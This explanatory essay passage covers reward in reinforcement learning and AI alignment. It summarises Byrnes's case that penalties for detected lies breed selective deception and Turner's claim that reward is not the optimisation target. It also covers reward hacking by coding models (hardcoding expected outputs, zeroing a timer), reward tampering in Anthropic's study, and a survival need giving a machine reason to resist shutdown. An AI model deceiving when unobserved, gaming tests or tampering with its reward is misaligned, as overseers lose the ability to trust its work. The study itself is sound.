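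### Punishing lies and punishing getting caught

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes extends his argument to any reward that depends only on outward actions and the state of the world. Nearly all rewards in current use, including those in RLHF, are of this kind. A penalty for lying can apply only to detected lies, so in practice it penalises getting caught.

Suppose an agent has 100 opportunities to deceive its supervisor, who would catch it on 90 of them. The agent's reward is 1 for each undetected deception, -1 for each detected one, and 0 for honesty.

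| Policy | Successful deceptions | Detected deceptions | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always be honest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always deceive | 10 | 90 | −80 |
| Deceive only when it will succeed | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Raising the penalty to 100 makes constant deception far worse, but the selective deceiver still earns 10. If the supervisor catches 99 lies out of 100, the selective deceiver's reward falls to 1, which is still more than an honest agent earns. In practice, an agent can't be certain which lies will succeed, so heavy penalties and good monitoring would deter many lies. But they would work by making deception risky, so an agent that became better at judging the risk would deceive more often.

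One response is to set traps by staging opportunities for an agent to misbehave and penalising it when it does. Byrnes supports this as a check but doubts that it would change what the agent wants. A prisoner caught several times trying to escape still wants to leave. He learns which attempts fail, and may walk out if a riot leaves the gate open.

Byrnes admits that the argument isn't airtight, because reinforcement learning doesn't always find the strategy with the highest reward. He also thinks the argument applies less to current chatbots, which get most of their abilities from pretraining on human writing. He is less sure this will hold for future models with much more training on verifiable rewards, since models trained this way have already shown some lying and cheating.

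The alternative would be a reward that depends partly on what happens inside the system. Byrnes believes human social instincts work this way, but says nobody knows how to build an equivalent. Curiosity rewards already use an agent's internal predictions, though he thinks they make alignment harder. The truth probes that learned to detect "Banana" are another reason for caution, since training a model to satisfy such a probe would reinforce whatever the probe had actually learned to detect.

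### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

Byrnes worries about agents that pursue whatever their reward measures. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, questions a stronger assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), that an agent trained by reward will want the reward itself. His argument starts from how training changes a model. In the simplest policy-gradient methods, the change is roughly

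change to the model = step size × reward × direction that makes the latest action more likely

The reward determines how far training moves the model. It need not play any part in the model's own calculations when it acts.

Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. As the robot does this, its network is processing information about rubbish, bins and arm movements, so training strengthens that processing. The robot may later learn that the button controls its training, but nothing so far has given it a reason to press the button. If it has come to pursue tidy rooms, it has a reason not to, because pressing the button would train it to press buttons and the rooms would stay untidy.

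Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that seek reward, because training selects equally strongly for anything that always goes along with reward. Suppose an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in training. An agent that seeks red objects will do as well as one that seeks the goal or the reward. The three behave differently only when something changes, for example when the goal turns blue. He also points to evolution, which selected for leaving descendants but produced people who often care more about other things.

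If Turner is right, a trained system can have an internal criterion in the sense used here, one that comes from training but that the system would go on applying after the rewards stopped. The criterion might also be the wrong one, since nobody who trained the agent wanted it to seek red objects. Byrnes gives a human example of goals that differ from reward. Many people avoid addictive drugs that their brains would find rewarding, and some alcoholics take medication that makes drinking unpleasant, which in effect changes their own reward. This is admirable in a person, but an AI agent that changed its own reward would worry its developers.

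### Systems that do seek reward

In 2023, Turner limited his argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without using a model of how the world will respond. Other systems use reward, or a prediction of it, to choose what to do. In Hackenburg and colleagues' system, for example, a reward model chose the chatbot's replies. The chatbot alone might not seek reward, but the combined system searched for it. The game-playing program AlphaZero similarly searches for the moves with the best predicted results.

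Even model-free training can produce a system that pursues reward. Suppose a network has to choose between two levers, and only the left one pays out during training. If the payout moves to the right after training, the network will go on choosing left, because it has learned only a habit. But if the payout moves repeatedly during training and the network also receives a record of its recent rewards, it can learn to try the other lever after a few failures. It will then keep switching sides when the payout moves, with no further training. Researchers call this meta-learning, because the network has learned a way of learning.

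Although its training method is model-free, the second network chooses its actions according to what brings reward, because it could observe its rewards and needed that information to do well. Whether training produces a reward seeker therefore depends on the task and on the information the system receives, and can't be determined from the type of algorithm alone.

Language models raise another difficulty for Turner's original argument. He had assumed that early in reinforcement learning, a system would have no thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. But pretraining has already exposed a language model to text about rewards and about AI systems that seek them. Turner has since withdrawn that part of his argument and says that reward-seeking is more likely than he believed in 2022. He still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously from ordinary training.

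### What reward hacking in 2025 showed

The dispute sharpened in 2025, when models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by writing the expected outputs into their code instead of solving the problem. Some of Turner's critics took this as proof that language models optimise for reward. Turner replied that such a model is optimising for passing the tests, not for reward.

The two goals usually lead to the same behaviour. To tell them apart, researchers would have to offer a model a choice between completing the task without reward and getting the reward without completing the task. Anthropic came close to such a test in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), training a model on a series of increasingly serious opportunities to cheat and then giving it the chance to edit the code that calculated its reward. The model did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Turner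 takes the low rate as support for his view. But the training had never rewarded this kind of tampering, so the few cases still suggest that a model trained to cheat in other ways can go on to tamper with its own reward.

Other cases are harder to classify. In one, a model told to make a function run faster overwrote the timer so that it showed zero. The model might have been trying to get a low reading, to complete the task as it understood it, or to earn a high reward. A model's written reasoning doesn't always show which, because "to get a higher reward" could be loose wording for doing well. Some researchers take the middle position that models try to solve "the task", but understand it as something closer to what training rewarded than to what the user meant.

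Models also differ in how readily they learn to cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than expected to produce reward hacking through reinforcement learning. In separate experiments, they trained models on examples of reward hacking, and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models went on to hack new coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. This fits Turner's claim that the results of training depend on what a model is already inclined to do, but it doesn't show which goal the cheating served.

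Faked test results are useless to someone who needs working code, whether the model faked them to pass the tests or to get reward. But knowing which goal it had helps predict what it will do next. Once the tests have passed, only a model that aims for reward has a reason to tamper with its recorded score.

### Relevance and staying alive

Philosophers face a similar puzzle about people. In a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx described two requirements for whatever serves as reward in humans. It should be simple enough to correspond to innate signals, but it should also be something of basic value that a person tries to achieve. The taste of sugar, for example, meets the first requirement better than the second.

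Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards (2012), in *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science*, argue that before a thinker can pursue any goal, it has to ignore almost everything. If a chess player had 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there would be about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences to consider. A rule for what to ignore isn't enough, because the player would need another rule to decide when the first one applies, and so on.

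Vervaeke and his co-authors also argue that relevance isn't a fixed property of things. The number of tiles on a bathroom wall is irrelevant to most people but not to someone ordering replacements. They compare relevance to biological fitness. Biologists have no complete list of the features that make an organism fit, since speed helps one species and stillness another, but they have a theory of natural selection. Vervaeke and his co-authors look for a similar account of relevance realisation, the process by which a thinker determines what matters. They describe it as continually balancing opposing needs, such as exploring new options and exploiting familiar ones.

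In *Naturalizing Relevance Realization*, Jaeger, Riedl, Vervaeke and colleagues (2024) connect this process to life. An organism dies unless it keeps taking in matter and energy to rebuild itself, so some things are good or bad for it whatever any observer thinks. They argue that an algorithm works on a problem for which someone has already decided what counts as an input, a move and a solution, whereas an organism has to turn an open-ended world into definite problems for itself. They conclude that no algorithm can fully capture how an organism does this.

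The bacterium *E. coli* is a simple example. It swims forward for about a second, tumbles to face a random direction, and swims again. If the concentration of an attractive chemical has risen over the last few seconds, it tumbles less often, so on average it moves towards the source. Sugar is food for the bacterium because its metabolism can use sugar to keep the cell going, not because anyone assigned the sugar a reward.

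A programmer could write the swimming rule in a few lines, and a simulated bacterium following it would move much like a real one. Jaeger and his co-authors can accept this, since nothing would happen to the program if it never reached the sugar. Their best argument is therefore about who or what the rule benefits, and it gives no reason to expect a machine to behave less intelligently than an organism.

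The argument that no list of rules can settle relevance is weaker against machines that learn. Language models don't work from a list that someone wrote in advance, and they can often find the one important sentence in a very long document, even though they have no metabolism. Jaeger's side could reply that the models learned what is relevant from text by living people, under a training objective that developers chose. That would be a good reason to call the standard borrowed, but a system can apply a borrowed standard well. Organisms are limited too. *E. coli* inherited only a handful of receptor types and can't respond to a danger that none of them detects.

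### Rewards for keeping a body in balance

A machine can have a reward based on needs. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Integrating Reward Collection and Physiological Stability*, built a model of animal learning around homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps variables such as temperature and water level within a safe range. A quantity called drive measures how far the body is from its ideal state, and

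reward = drive before the action − drive after it

Suppose the only variable is temperature, the ideal is 37 °C, and drive is the square of the distance from it. Warming from 35 °C to 36 °C reduces drive from 4 to 1, which gives a reward of 3. Warming from 36 °C to 37 °C gives a reward of 1, and warming from 37 °C to 38 °C gives a reward of −1. The same amount of warmth can therefore be very valuable, slightly valuable or harmful, depending on the body's temperature. This captures part of relevance realisation, since a fire matters to a cold animal and not to a hot one.

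An agent cannot gain by cooling itself down for the pleasure of warming up again. Cooling from 37 °C to 35 °C gives a reward of −4, and returning gives +4, so the total is zero. If each later reward counts for 10% less than the one before, the return is worth only 3.6 and the agent loses 0.4. Keramati and Gutkin prove more generally that, when later rewards count for less, maximising total reward is equivalent to minimising the body's deviations from its ideal state, with later deviations also counting for less.

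A reward for keeping its own temperature near 37 °C is intrinsic to a machine, but a designer chose the variable and its ideal value, so it's fair to ask whether the need belongs to the machine. The designer's choice can't be the whole difference between the machine and an animal, because no animal chose its own body temperature either; evolution set it.

A better test is what happens when the variable leaves its range. If a person's temperature falls far enough, her organs fail, including the brain that helps control it. In a simulation, a number labelled "temperature" can fall to zero and the program will run as before, unless the designer has written a rule to stop it. A robot whose computer runs on its own battery is in between. Its controller depends on the charge, but the robot doesn't rebuild its own parts as a cell does, and someone can recharge it after it has stopped. Whether a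 system has a need of its own seems to be a matter of degree, and a homeostatic reward alone does little to give it one.

The same test shows why tampering with the signal differs between a program and an animal. A program that could write to its own memory could set the temperature reading to 37 and collect the reward, much as self-grading models inflated their marks. An animal can dull its hunger with a drug, but it will still starve if it doesn't eat.

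### A standard of one's own can still be wrong

Even if organisms have standards of their own, those standards are about survival, and survival doesn't always favour the truth. In 1969, the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* is attracted to some chemicals that it can hardly use as food. Its receptors respond to the shape of a molecule, which is usually, but not always, a good guide to nutrition. The animal in Keramati and Gutkin's model can also be misled, because it judges a meal by taste before digesting it, so a sweetener without calories can seem to meet a need that it doesn't.

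An animal can do better by making more mistakes. Suppose a rustle in the grass means a snake 2% of the time, and a bite is 500 times as bad as the effort of jumping away. If jumping away counts as 1 unit of harm, ignoring the rustle does 0.02 × 500 = 10 units of harm on average. An animal that treats every rustle as a snake therefore does better, although it's wrong 49 times out of 50. A system rewarded only for correct predictions would learn to say there was no snake, and would be right 98% of the time.

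People can care about truth for its own sake, even when it does nothing for their survival, so a living thing can have standards beyond staying alive. Giving a machine a need to survive would make accuracy useful to it only where accuracy helped it keep going, so it would not give the machine that concern for truth. It would also give the machine a reason to resist being switched off. Anyone can check a calculator's answer to 17 × 23 against arithmetic, even though the calculator has no stake in whether the answer is 391.
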